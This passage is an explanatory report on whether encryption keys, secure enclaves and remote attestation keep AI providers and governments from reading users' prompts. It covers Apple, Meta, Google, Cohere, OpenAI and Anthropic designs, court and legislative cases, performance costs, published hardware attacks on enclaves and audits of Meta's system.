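Stuckey did not explain how the model would read messages that OpenAI could not. If the device encrypts only the saved history, OpenAI can still read the live prompt. If the device also encrypts the live prompt, OpenAI needs enclaves or some other way to process it without seeing it. Stuckey also promised automated systems to detect safety problems, with a small team of human reviewers for the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life. At least in those cases, OpenAI would have to receive some readable text, and a court might then order the company to route more conversations the same way. In *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*, law professor Mikołaj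 Barczentewicz warned that a court could force the company to weaken the protection for future conversations, and argued that technical protection will need legal protection to last.

OpenAI described the work as "in active development" in November 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI's security page listed encryption in transit and at rest, the two measures the European regulators had found insufficient. The private service OpenAI said it was testing in November 2026 runs on enclaves, so the company seems to have accepted that keys on the device are not enough on their own.

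### Three cases in which the keys were within reach

Ladar Levison ran Lavabit, an encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users. In the summer of 2013 the FBI wanted data on one of them, who later turned out to be Edward Snowden, the contractor who had leaked National Security Agency documents. Levison resisted, and offered to collect the data on that account himself. The government instead obtained an order for the private keys that protected every Lavabit user's connections. Levison delivered them as eleven pages of tiny print, which prosecutors called illegible, and the judge fined the company $5,000 a day until it supplied a usable copy. Lavabit complied after two days, and Levison then shut it down. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, mainly because Levison had not raised the central legal arguments in the lower court.

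Lavabit encrypted its paying customers' stored mail with keys that depended on their passwords, and advertised that it could not read that mail. But users sent their passwords to the server when they logged in, and mail passed through it in readable form. Anyone with the keys to Lavabit's encrypted connections and a tap on the line could have collected the passwords and the mail. Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, pointed this out at the time and argued that Lavabit's encryption amounted to a promise not to look. An AI service that encrypts its archives but receives prompts in readable form has the same weakness.

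The Chinese government's access to Chinese users' iCloud data depended on where Apple kept the keys and who ran the data centres. Until 2018 Apple kept the encryption keys for Chinese iCloud accounts in the United States, so Chinese authorities had to go through American courts. In February 2018, to comply with a new Chinese law, Apple transferred the accounts to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government and moved the keys to China. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Chinese state employees ran the data centres and that Apple had given up the key-storage hardware it used elsewhere because China would not approve it. Apple said that it still controlled the keys and had never compromised its users' security, and the newspaper found no evidence that officials had broken in. They may not have needed to, since Apple gave Chinese authorities iCloud content in nine cases in the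 three years after the law took effect, compared with none in the three years before.

The FBI needed only a warrant to get BitLocker keys from Microsoft. BitLocker encrypts the disk of many Windows computers automatically, and Microsoft encourages people to store a recovery key on its servers in case they forget their password. Brewster's *Microsoft gave FBI keys to unlock encrypted data, exposing major privacy flaw* reports that in early 2025 the FBI, which was investigating alleged fraud in Guam's Covid unemployment programme, served Microsoft with a warrant for the recovery keys to three laptops, and Microsoft supplied them. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft receives about twenty such requests a year and often cannot help because the user never uploaded a key. The encryption itself seems to have held. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears*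 cites a 2025 court document in which a forensic expert at another federal agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, admitted that the agency had no tools to break into BitLocker devices. Whether the police could read the disk depended on where the user had saved the backup key, a choice many people probably never notice making.

### Microsoft under oath in France

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned two Microsoft France executives under oath. A senator asked Anton Carniaux, the head of legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. Carniaux answered "No, I cannot guarantee it", according to PPC Land, and added that it had never happened. heise online's *Not sovereign* reported that Microsoft could refuse only formally unfounded requests and needed American permission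 to tell the customer about them. ActuIA quotes the company's representatives as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Pierre Lagarde, Microsoft's technical director for the public sector, told the senators that since January 2025 European customers' data had not left the EU, even for processing. Keeping data in the EU does little against the CLOUD Act, which covers data held abroad.

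Carniaux was asked about data in general, not about data under a customer-held key. In May 2026, a lower house inquiry chaired by Latombe pressed Microsoft, Google and Amazon harder on customer-held keys (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, testified that the company could not supply data when the keys were in the customer's vault in a confidential computing setup, or when the data was in a cloud certified under SecNumCloud, France's strictest security label. This left open whether a customer-held key is enough without confidential computing. De Bilbao also said that Microsoft never gives authorities its customers' encryption keys, which is hard to reconcile with the BitLocker case unless "customers" means only cloud customers.

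Arnaud David of Amazon Web Services said that the law requires a company to hand over only data it can technically access, and that Amazon's servers prevent it from having that access. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud said that Google answers judges' requests even when the material it supplies is unusable. Latombe doubted that companies could give exact counts of requests they are legally required to keep secret. Microsoft and Amazon were asked repeatedly whether they would obey a final American order, and neither ever gave a plain yes or no.

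French politicians have mostly responded by looking for providers outside American jurisdiction. In April 2026 France chose the French company Scaleway to replace Microsoft as host of its national health database, according to PYMNTS's *France Moves Health Data Hub to Domestic Cloud Provider* (2026). A Senate bill would extend protection from foreign law to more public contracts. Certified service costs 25 to 40 per cent more than the same provider's uncertified service, according to Richard (2025) in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*. The Senate's law committee limited the bill to sensitive data and delayed it until 2030. Moving to a French host protects against American orders but not French ones.

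### What would settle the question

For stored records, the most useful evidence would be a public case in which a provider received a valid order, asked an outside key manager for access, was refused and could produce only encrypted data. The French testimony does not include such a case. If a company has never disclosed a customer's data, that may be because the keys stopped it, because its lawyers won, or because nobody asked. Companies could separate these explanations by counting, in their transparency reports, the orders they answered with unreadable data. Customers can also test key revocation themselves, as OpenAI already advises them to do in a trial workspace. An independent auditor could run the same test and then search the provider's backups, logs and search indexes for readable copies.

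Testing the keys would not help with live prompts, because everyone agrees that an ordinary provider reads those prompts. Protecting them depends on whether the model can run somewhere the provider cannot look. OpenAI could let outsiders judge its plan by publishing where the model and the safety checks will run, and what text leaves that place when a check raises an alarm.

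## How secure enclaves and remote attestation shut the operator out

Whoever runs a server can normally see everything it is doing. The operating system manages the memory of every program on the machine, so its administrator can inspect any of them. Cloud companies also run a hypervisor beneath the operating system to divide one physical machine among several customers, and it can read all of their memory. A secure enclave blocks this access. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, and it prevents all other software, including the operating system and the hypervisor, from reading the contents. It also turns off the debugging tools that engineers would otherwise use to watch a program run.

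Most enclaves in current AI services contain a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. But large models do most of their arithmetic on a separate chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU), so the protection has to cover that chip and the connection to it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. A GPU with its own confidential mode, such as Nvidia's H100, receives encrypted data and decrypts it internally. Engineers can also reserve an ordinary GPU for the enclave, but then the data crosses to it unencrypted, which leaves room for some attacks.

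An operator could still run an ordinary server and call it an enclave, so the user's device needs remote attestation to check.

### One prompt, from phone to answer

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a good example because Apple has described it in detail. Suppose someone asks an iPhone to explain a letter from a debt collector, and the task needs a bigger model than the phone can run.

The preparation starts before the question. When one of Apple's servers starts up, its hardware takes a measurement of the software as it loads. A measurement is a hash, which is a short number calculated from the whole of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the number, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different program that produces the same one. Apple's servers also refuse to run any program that Apple has not signed and approved for that particular server. Apple locks down the entire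 machine in this way, where Intel's and AMD's enclaves fence off part of a shared one. (Confusingly, Apple uses the name Secure Enclave for a small component in its chips that guards the keys.)

The server also has a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key cannot leave the hardware. The hardware signs a statement that contains both the measurement and the public key. If the statement contained only the measurement, a dishonest operator could show the phone a statement from a genuine enclave, then give the phone the public key of some other machine.

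The phone can check the signature because the chip's key comes with a certificate that traces back to the chip's maker, which is Apple for these servers and Intel, AMD or Nvidia for most others. The chip maker is the root of trust, which is why Gillmor worried about who could obtain its signing keys.

When the user asks about the letter, the phone contacts Apple's load balancer, which distributes work among the servers, and gets a short list of servers that are likely to be free. The phone checks each server's certificate and looks for the measurement in a transparency log, where Apple lists its software releases. It sends nothing to a server that fails either check. It encrypts the request, then encrypts its key separately for each remaining server. The rest of Apple's data centre, including the load balancer, handles only encrypted text.

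Apple could still learn a lot from seeing who sends requests and when, so the phone sends its request through a relay that another company runs, using a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. The relay sees the phone's internet address but cannot read the request, and Apple receives the request without the address. Apple still needs to know that the request comes from a genuine customer, so the phone attaches a single-use token made with a blind signature. Apple signs the token in a disguised form, and the phone removes the disguise before using it. Apple can recognise its own signature but cannot tell which phone it signed the token for.

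One server on the list decrypts the request, and the model reads the letter and writes an explanation. The server encrypts the reply for the phone and deletes the request. If the job needs several servers, the first one checks the others on the phone's behalf.

The phone has now confirmed that a particular program is running on a particular kind of machine, but not that the program is honest. Somebody has to read the program to find that out, and the version they read has to be the version that runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that several parties build the program from the same source code and check that the results match exactly. However, Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes an encrypted service for business customers, acknowledges that some of the low-level software from the chip maker and the cloud platform is closed. Attestation can prove that this software is a known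 version, but customers cannot inspect it.

### Releasing a key only to approved software

Attestation can also control which programs can use a stored key. In OpenAI's service for business customers, the outside key manager cannot distinguish between OpenAI reopening an old chat for an employee and searching it for a court. With attested key release, the key manager gives the key only to one specific program.

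Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how this works when the secret is the model itself.

1. The company that owns the model stores it in encrypted form and keeps the key in a key manager.
2. The enclave starts and creates a temporary pair of keys. It sends the key manager a signed statement that contains its measurement and its temporary public key.
3. The key manager checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
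4. If they match, the key manager encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only that enclave can open it.

Customers can use the same method for their own data, which may be why the president of Microsoft France mentioned confidential computing together with the customer's own vault in her testimony. The vault protects stored records, and the enclave protects them while a program uses them.

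The weak point is whoever can change the key manager's rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who takes over the administrator's account at a cloud company could edit the policy and give themselves permission to decrypt. A court could order the administrator to make the same edit. Attested release therefore adds little protection against compulsion if the AI provider is the administrator, but if the customer is, the government has to go to the customer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe keeping the key manager inside an enclave, where nobody can edit its rules from outside, though they say this is harder to build.

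### Apple's five requirements

Apple's engineers set five requirements for Private Cloud Compute in 2024 and explained how they meant to enforce each one.

1. Stateless computation. The server may use the data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterwards. The program deletes each request when it has replied, and Apple regularly discards the areas of memory that handled requests, in case anything remains there. The server encrypts its disk with a random key that it replaces at every restart and never stores. After a restart, nobody can read what was on the disk before.

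2. Enforceable guarantees. The promises must rest on technical limits, and only on parts of the system that Apple can constrain and analyse. In an ordinary service, a load balancer often decrypts the traffic, but Apple's load balancers have no keys. On the server itself, separate processes handle the first stage of each request, so that a malicious request that takes over one of them doesn't immediately reach the rest.

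3. No privileged runtime access. Besides leaving out remote log-in, Apple left out general-purpose logging, and a server can send out only the measurements and error reports that Apple specified in advance. Software like this can still have bugs. In August 2026, Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, reported that a researcher had found a flaw that allowed files to be written with the highest privileges and telemetry to be redirected.

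4. Non-targetability. The load balancer doesn't know who is asking, so it cannot favour particular servers for particular people. Each request is readable only by the few servers on the phone's list, which limits what any one compromised server can collect. Apple says that outsiders could detect skewed lists by analysing them statistically.

5. Verifiable transparency. Researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that it is the software in use. Apple publishes the software of every production release within 90 days of listing it and provides tools for running a version of it on a Mac. Whether a court could make Apple list an altered version is a separate problem.

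OpenAI could obey the order it received in May 2025 by not deleting its logs. Under these requirements, Apple has no logs of these requests, so to obey a similar order it would have to write different software, sign it, list it publicly and install it on its servers. That is still possible, but it is much more work and much harder to hide.

### What each party could hand over

If the design works as described, no single party has both the user's identity and the readable prompt.

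| Party | What it holds | What an order could get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | The user's internet address, and the time and size of each encrypted request | A list of addresses that used the service, with times |
| Load balancer | Encrypted requests, the type of model each one needs, and anonymous tokens | Encrypted text and traffic records, with no names |
| Compute node (the server that runs the model) | The readable prompt and answer while it is responding, and a private key it cannot export | The machine, with nothing readable from earlier requests |
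| Model provider | The model, the source code, customers' account details, and usually the power to approve new software | Account details, the model, and possibly approval of altered software |
| Chip maker | The root keys that certify its chips | No prompts, but its keys would let someone pass off a fake enclave as real |

A government could serve orders on several of the parties that run the system. The relay's operator can see who sent something at 10:14 and how long it was, and the load balancer's operator can see that an encrypted request of about that size arrived a moment later. By matching the two, investigators might work out that a particular person used the service and roughly how much they wrote. They would still not know what the person wrote, but they could seize the person's phone, where the question and answer may still be readable.

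The table makes the parties look more separate than they often are. On its own servers, Apple runs the load balancer and the compute nodes, provides the model and designs the chips, so one order to Apple reaches four of the five rows. Fastly and Cloudflare run the fifth, the relay, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an online forum post. The post adds that either company, if it colluded with Apple, could help identify a user's requests and steer them to a compromised server. Both are American companies, so a US court could try to compel that collusion, but the attack would also require a compromised server.

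### Apple moves into Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple gave some of these roles to other companies. Apple had built its newest models with technology from Google's Gemini, and for the most demanding tasks it wanted to run them on Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the five requirements from 2024 and changes the hardware that enforces them. Intel's TDX protects the main processor, Nvidia's confidential mode protects the GPU, and Google's Titan chip checks that the machine has started correctly.

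Apple's engineers assumed that someone who controls the machine outside the enclave might find a way to spy on what happens inside, so they extended the rules on published software and privileged access to the whole machine, down to the firmware. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, said that Google and Apple had built open-source software for the part of the machine that surrounds the enclave, so that outsiders can inspect that software too. A separate enclave, which receives no input from outside, holds the keys.

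The most useful change for resisting government orders is that Apple requires attestation with roots of trust from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. Someone who obtained one chip maker's signing keys could not fake a server with those keys alone. Apple also keeps a permanent public record of the Google machines in the system, and its phones trust only software that Apple has approved. A government could therefore order Google to give it access to the building and the machines, but to change the software it would still have to order Apple. Because all four companies are American, the arrangement protects users better against a rogue employee or a stolen key than against the US government.

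Apple said it would phase in the Google-hosted system's full set of protections over a summer preview, so the earliest users did not have all of them. Apple does not appear to have announced that the full set is in place. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) noted in July that the service was still a preview, with an updated security guide due later in the year. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, has compared two versions of the guide's table of contents. The newer one adds chapters on several features, but none of the chapter titles mentions Google-hosted machines. The comparison is undated, so Apple may have added a chapter on them since. For now, Apple has only promised the protections on Google's servers, though they are well documented on its own.

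### Meta, Google and Cohere

Meta calls its version Private Processing. It began as a way to add AI features to WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages, without giving Meta the messages. Meta made the features optional, and a WhatsApp setting lets people keep a sensitive chat out of them. That setting matters because summarizing a group chat sends everyone's messages to the enclave, including those of people who never chose to use the feature.

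Incognito Chat, announced in May in Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), uses the same enclaves. It keeps no text, so users cannot look up old conversations either, as The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* (2026) explained. Meta also plans Sidechat, a feature that will read an existing WhatsApp conversation and give one participant private advice about it.

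Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models, in November 2025. Its technical brief from that month, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), describes enclaves on AMD processors for the servers that handle requests. The models run on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, for which Google claims security "comparable to" that of an ordinary enclave, based on its Titan chip. Google therefore makes the root of trust for machines it also runs, as Apple does on its own servers.

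The attestation in that first version was also largely internal. The phone checked the server at the front, and the servers behind it checked one another using Google's own key store and reference values. This protects users against a single dishonest employee, but less so against a court order requiring Google to approve a different machine. Google promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google published an updated brief, a public record of its server software, and an audit.

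The relays at both companies have had faults. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reported that the auditor NCC Group had found a way to unmask some users of Google's relay by analyzing traffic timing. Google rated the risk as low because so many people use the system at once. According to the forum post on private AI clouds, the security firm Trail of Bits found a flaw in Meta's implementation of Oblivious HTTP that could also have revealed who sent a request. Neither flaw exposed the text, but both mattered because non-targetability requires that nobody can link a request to a person.

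Cohere, a Canadian company, sells AI models to businesses. On 16 September 2026 it introduced an encrypted version of Model Vault, which gives each customer dedicated machines. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the encrypted version combines Intel or AMD enclaves with Nvidia GPUs, and that every answer comes with an attestation report. An Intel service checks the measurements. Kerner could not establish whether a full check happens with every request or only when the machine starts, which matters because a start-up check gives little evidence of what happens to the machine later. Cohere says it will publish the code that runs the model so that auditors can look for leaks.

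Each customer has its own machines, so Cohere knows which company is sending the requests even though it cannot read them. Cohere acknowledges that an observer could still see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they use, and that the operator can stop the machine at any time. Enclaves therefore do not help a provider keep a promise to keep its service running. An order like the export-control directive that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 would work just as well on a model inside an enclave.

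A US court might have trouble compelling Cohere, which is Canadian, but it could still compel the US companies that Cohere's attestation depends on. Cohere has signed a merger agreement with Aleph Alpha of Germany, and the combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. But the chips come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and the attestation service comes from Intel.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

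None of the three best-known chatbots appears to offer ordinary users a mode like Meta's.

OpenAI has come closest. It introduced Private Inference, a service for businesses, at its developer conference on 29 September 2026, and on 25 November Sam Altman said that a small group of customers had begun testing it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the service is in alpha, an early test stage, and that OpenAI has not published a price.

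Locked Chats, a similar-sounding feature that ordinary ChatGPT users got in October 2026, hides chosen conversations behind a PIN. It doesn't change how OpenAI stores them or whether it uses them for training, according to Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*. The PIN protects a conversation from somebody who picks up the user's phone, but OpenAI can still read it and a court can still order OpenAI to produce it.

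Anthropic studied enclaves in detail with Pattern Labs in 2025. The study contains a reference design and a list of risks, but it did not come with a service for customers. Much of it is about protecting Anthropic's interests as well as the user's. It suggests using enclaves to stop a model's host from stealing it, and even to prevent the owner from accessing the finished model if the model is dangerous enough.

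In September 2026 Anthropic took a different approach for business customers with a programme abbreviated as EFS. According to 凤凰网, the data stays in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys, and alerts from automated monitoring go to the customer without any Anthropic employee reviewing them. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS and aimed to make it generally available in the autumn. Customers had been pressing for something similar. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. EFS covers stored records, and the published description doesn't mention any way to keep live prompts off Anthropic's servers.

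Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models, but only for particular features, initially on Pixel phones, where owners can check in the settings which requests went to the system. Google has not presented it as a mode of the Gemini chatbot, so people using the chatbot should assume that Google can read their conversations.

### What it costs in speed

Secure enclaves slow AI models less than people often assume. The GPU computes on unencrypted data inside its own chip, so the arithmetic runs about as fast as it would without an enclave. Most of the delay comes from encrypting and decrypting data that moves between the main processor and the GPU.

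In 2024, researchers at Phala, a company that sells enclave computing, found that the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100 GPU slowed most typical chatbot requests by less than 7 per cent, and that the slowdown almost disappeared for larger models and longer texts. A big model does far more calculation for each word it moves, so encryption takes up a smaller share of the time. In 2025, a team led by Marcin Chrapek at ETH Zurich, which has no such commercial interest, measured a performance loss of 4 to 8 per cent on the same GPU, and the loss also shrank as the workload grew.

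Newer hardware may do better. According to *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security* (Williams, 2026), Google announced the TPU 8tx in November 2026, a version of its training chip with built-in confidential computing, and said that the protection barely slowed it. That is the seller's own claim. Google also says that the 8tx responds up to twice as quickly as the chip it derives from, but this comparison doesn't isolate the protection's effect on speed.

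These figures leave out the extra stop at the relay, the time attestation takes at the start of a connection, and the engineers needed to build the system. Cohere nevertheless charges the same for the encrypted version of Model Vault as for the ordinary one, so at least one seller has found the extra cost small enough to absorb.

### What the provider and the user give up

The bigger drawback is that these designs limit what the service can do. Apple's original design deletes everything after each reply, so the phone has to send any context again with the next question. Incognito Chat has no history. These rules make it hard to build an assistant that remembers a person's preferences, projects and past conversations, and memory is one of the main things AI companies now sell.

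Google plans to get round this by combining enclaves with keys on the user's device. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced that each user would have an encrypted store in Google's cloud, with the keys held only on the user's devices. When the model needs data from the store, the device connects to an enclave over an encrypted channel. The enclave decrypts the data, answers, saves anything new and encrypts it all again. Google says this could, for example, let users continue a conversation from phone to laptop, but it has not yet released such a product.

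With memory of this kind, a government that broke into an enclave at the right moment could get months of a person's conversations, rather than just the requests the enclave was handling at the time. An order to Google for the stored copy would still produce only encrypted text. Apple seems to be moving in the same direction more cautiously. The newer contents list of its security guide includes an agent that can hold a multi-turn conversation over one connection, with a limit on what it carries from one request to the next.

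Agents are harder to protect because they need information from outside the enclave. If a model in an enclave searches the web for a particular debt collector, the search engine sees the query. Apple's guide describes private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for getting a record from a database without revealing which record. That can work for a database whose owner cooperates, but not for the web as a whole.

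The provider also can't train on the conversations, which is what attracts some customers. In September 2026 VentureBeat reported that OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private work had helped one of its models solve part of a famous problem about the flow of fluids. But the provider loses useful information, because engineers learn what to fix from failed conversations. Google recovers a little of this information by computing usage statistics inside enclaves too, with open-source software that releases only anonymous totals. It can learn how often people use a feature, but it cannot read a conversation in which the feature gave bad advice.

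Moderation is harder for the same reason. A filter inside the enclave can refuse requests, but with anonymous tokens the company cannot link ten refused requests to one account and close it. Outsiders also cannot fully close the accountability gap that Christakis and Swire described. Researchers can test the model with their own questions, but they cannot see how it behaves with a real user in trouble.

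Business services can send alerts to the customer, because the customer is a company with its own responsibilities. Anthropic's EFS does this. OpenAI combines Private Inference with Private Safety Processing, a system introduced in August 2026 to look for misuse without exposing the content, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026). OpenAI says its staff can complete their reviews without seeing the underlying text, but some result must still reach them, even if it is only a label. If OpenAI keeps a record of which customers its checks have flagged, a court can demand that record, even though nobody at the company has read the flagged conversations.

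## Do enclaves hold against whoever controls the machines?

An enclave protects a prompt from other software on the server, but someone may also open the server's case. An ordinary intruder would have to get past the data centre's guards, cameras and locked cages, but the company that owns the building already has access, and a government can order it to use that access. In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks that need little equipment.

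### Three cheap attacks

A processor can hold only a little data, so it encrypts most of an enclave's data and stores it in memory modules, small boards that slot into the server's motherboard. In all three attacks, the researchers put a circuit board called an interposer between a memory module and its slot, where they could observe or manipulate the encrypted traffic.

Server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can learn a lot from the repetitions. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the switch to deterministic encryption allowed a server to protect a terabyte.

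| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Access they needed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Protected data from Intel and AMD servers with the older DDR4 memory | Limited access to the motherboard, and control of the server's software | Under 50 euros |
| WireTap | The attestation key of an Intel server with DDR4 memory, within 45 minutes | Physical access to the server | Under 1,000 dollars |
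| TEE.fail | Attestation keys from Intel servers with the newer DDR5 memory, and secret keys from inside an AMD enclave | Physical access, and control of the operating system | Under 1,000 dollars |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM. They say that the attack leaves no trace and that software updates cannot easily fix it, because the weakness is in the hardware. They suggested that somebody might get the access it requires through a data centre's maintenance staff, or through state surveillance on the scale that Edward Snowden revealed.

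WireTap targeted SGX, an older Intel enclave that protects a single program. It stole the attestation key, which the server uses to sign statements about its software. Anyone with the key can sign the same statements for a machine that protects nothing, and the researchers used it to decrypt data on two blockchain networks, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

TEE.fail, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, matters most for AI services because it works on current hardware. Chuang and colleagues took keys from Intel machines that attestation reported as fully up to date. With those keys, they could forge attestations for both SGX and TDX, the Intel enclave that Apple uses in Google's data centres. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about 170,000 dollars.

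Nvidia's attestation proves that a GPU is genuine but doesn't tie it to a particular enclave, so the researchers presented a report from another computer's GPU as their own. They ran a chatbot's interface with no protection, and it still passed both checks. A user's device would have received valid signatures and sent the user's prompts to an ordinary server. The researchers also extracted signing keys from a program in an enclave on AMD's newest server chips, despite a feature AMD had added to stop an earlier software attack.

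An outsider would find it difficult to take over the operating system and smuggle in an interposer, although Goodin (2025) reported in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that one version of the TEE.fail equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase. Neither step is difficult for a company that installs the operating system itself and doesn't need to hide the interposer.

These attacks can't reveal requests made before somebody installs the equipment, because services like Apple's and Meta's don't keep them. At Meta, the phone and the server also agree on fresh encryption keys for each session, so someone who recorded the encrypted traffic and later broke into a server could not read the earlier sessions. A government order to record a person's future conversations might therefore succeed, but an order for past ones would still fail.

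### The chip makers say they never promised this

AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it would not release a fix for Battering RAM because the attack fell outside its published threat model, the list of attackers a product is meant to withstand. Four weeks later, it took the same position on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research did not change its view that such attacks were out of scope. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection would significantly raise the cost of running servers. Nvidia said physical controls reduce the risk.

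The security expert Bruce Schneier replied on Schneier on Security that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Customers could easily have got that impression. Goodin found that Nvidia had claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", that Meta had repeated a similar claim from an industry group, and that Anthropic had written that enclaves include protections against physical attacks. HD Moore, a veteran security researcher, told Goodin he was surprised that the chip makers excluded physical access when "it's the entire point".

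Enclaves rely on trust in the chip maker, which offers no assurance against a company that tampers with its own machines. That exclusion matters more than the marketing when the company is an AI provider under government orders.

The chip makers have since made some changes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) describes a different physical attack, which might let somebody run their own code on the security processor inside AMD's chips. AMD considered this attack outside its threat model too, but had fixed it in updates released from November 2025. Intel has introduced Platform Ownership Endorsements, which let a machine's owner sign a certificate saying that the machine is theirs.

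Neither change fixes the way the chips encrypt memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix this on current processors with an update. Sakurai thinks it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix (*TEE Anchor*, 2026).

### Attacks that leave the case closed

Two results from 2026 suggest that an operator may not always need physical access to the hardware to break an enclave. One attack, Fabricked, gives a malicious cloud company full access to the memory of an AMD enclave and lets it forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. The attack exploits a flaw in how the processor routes memory traffic while it starts up. It needs no physical access and succeeded every time in the researchers' tests.

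The other result concerns AMD's EPYC Milan, a server chip released in 2021. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to use software alone to extract the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD's chips use a new key for each version of their security software, so that users can reject machines running outdated software. Anyone with the secret can also calculate the keys for later versions, so a machine that appears up to date may not be.

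A service could protect users from the Milan flaw by having their devices reject that chip. Flaws like these affect particular products, and chip makers can often fix them. The interposer attacks, by contrast, exploit a design choice that Intel and AMD share. But an order is much easier to carry out quietly if it requires only software than if technicians have to open machines.

### What two audits of Meta's system found

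Meta hired two security firms to examine Private Processing, the enclave system behind its private AI features in WhatsApp. Trail of Bits reviewed it in February 2025, with access to the source code and Meta's servers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025), the firm's report, lists 28 issues, including eight it rated high severity.

- Two of the eight involved data that the measurement left out. Somebody inside Meta could have used that data to change how an enclave behaved, and the attestation would still have looked correct.
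- Three involved missing checks. Users' phones accepted old attestations, for example, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have impersonated it indefinitely.
- Two made it harder for outsiders to find or check every version of the software.
- One was that phones would trust any genuine AMD chip, wherever it was and whoever owned it.

By the end of the review, Meta had fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It explained why it left the other eight unfixed, all of which were low severity or informational. Two of the partly fixed issues were high severity. Outsiders could not rebuild all of Meta's software from public source code to check it, and the phones' trust in machines that weren't Meta's needed further work.

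Trail of Bits concluded in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026) that the problems it found "weren't fundamental flaws in the TEE model". It blamed gaps in how Meta built and deployed the system, and expected other companies to make similar mistakes. The audit is good evidence about the attacks the firm tested, but the firm did not try to tamper with the hardware. It also listed several scenarios as out of scope, including specialised physical attacks on machines in Meta's own data centres and collusion between Meta and Fastly, the company that relays users' requests.

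Those are the attacks a government would probably ask for. Hess and colleagues noted that advanced attackers might have legal authority to demand surveillance, but none of the scenarios they examined involved Meta itself carrying out such a demand.

The other firm, NCC Group, spent 115 working days on the summarisation feature. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, reported 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. They considered one kind of physical attack, disturbing a chip to make it malfunction, and judged it improbable provided that phones accept only Meta's own machines. The attacker would need access, custom tools, advanced skills, time and perhaps luck. Their report came five weeks before the announcement of Battering RAM. That attack uses an interposer, which works differently, but the researchers behind it made the tools look much cheaper,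 and an operator has the access and the time.

### Inspected hardware and a public list of machines

Companies that use enclaves don't rely on the chip alone. When Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, it said that it takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch. Apple checks the servers again when they reach the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. A server gets the certificate that iPhones look for only after these checks. Apple's chips also have memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no slot for an interposer, and none of the three teams attacked them.

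Hess and colleagues recommended similar measures to Meta, including locked enclosures, numbered seals, and switches that cut the power when somebody opens a case, to erase the keys in memory. They also recommended that Meta issue a certificate for each approved processor and publish the list.

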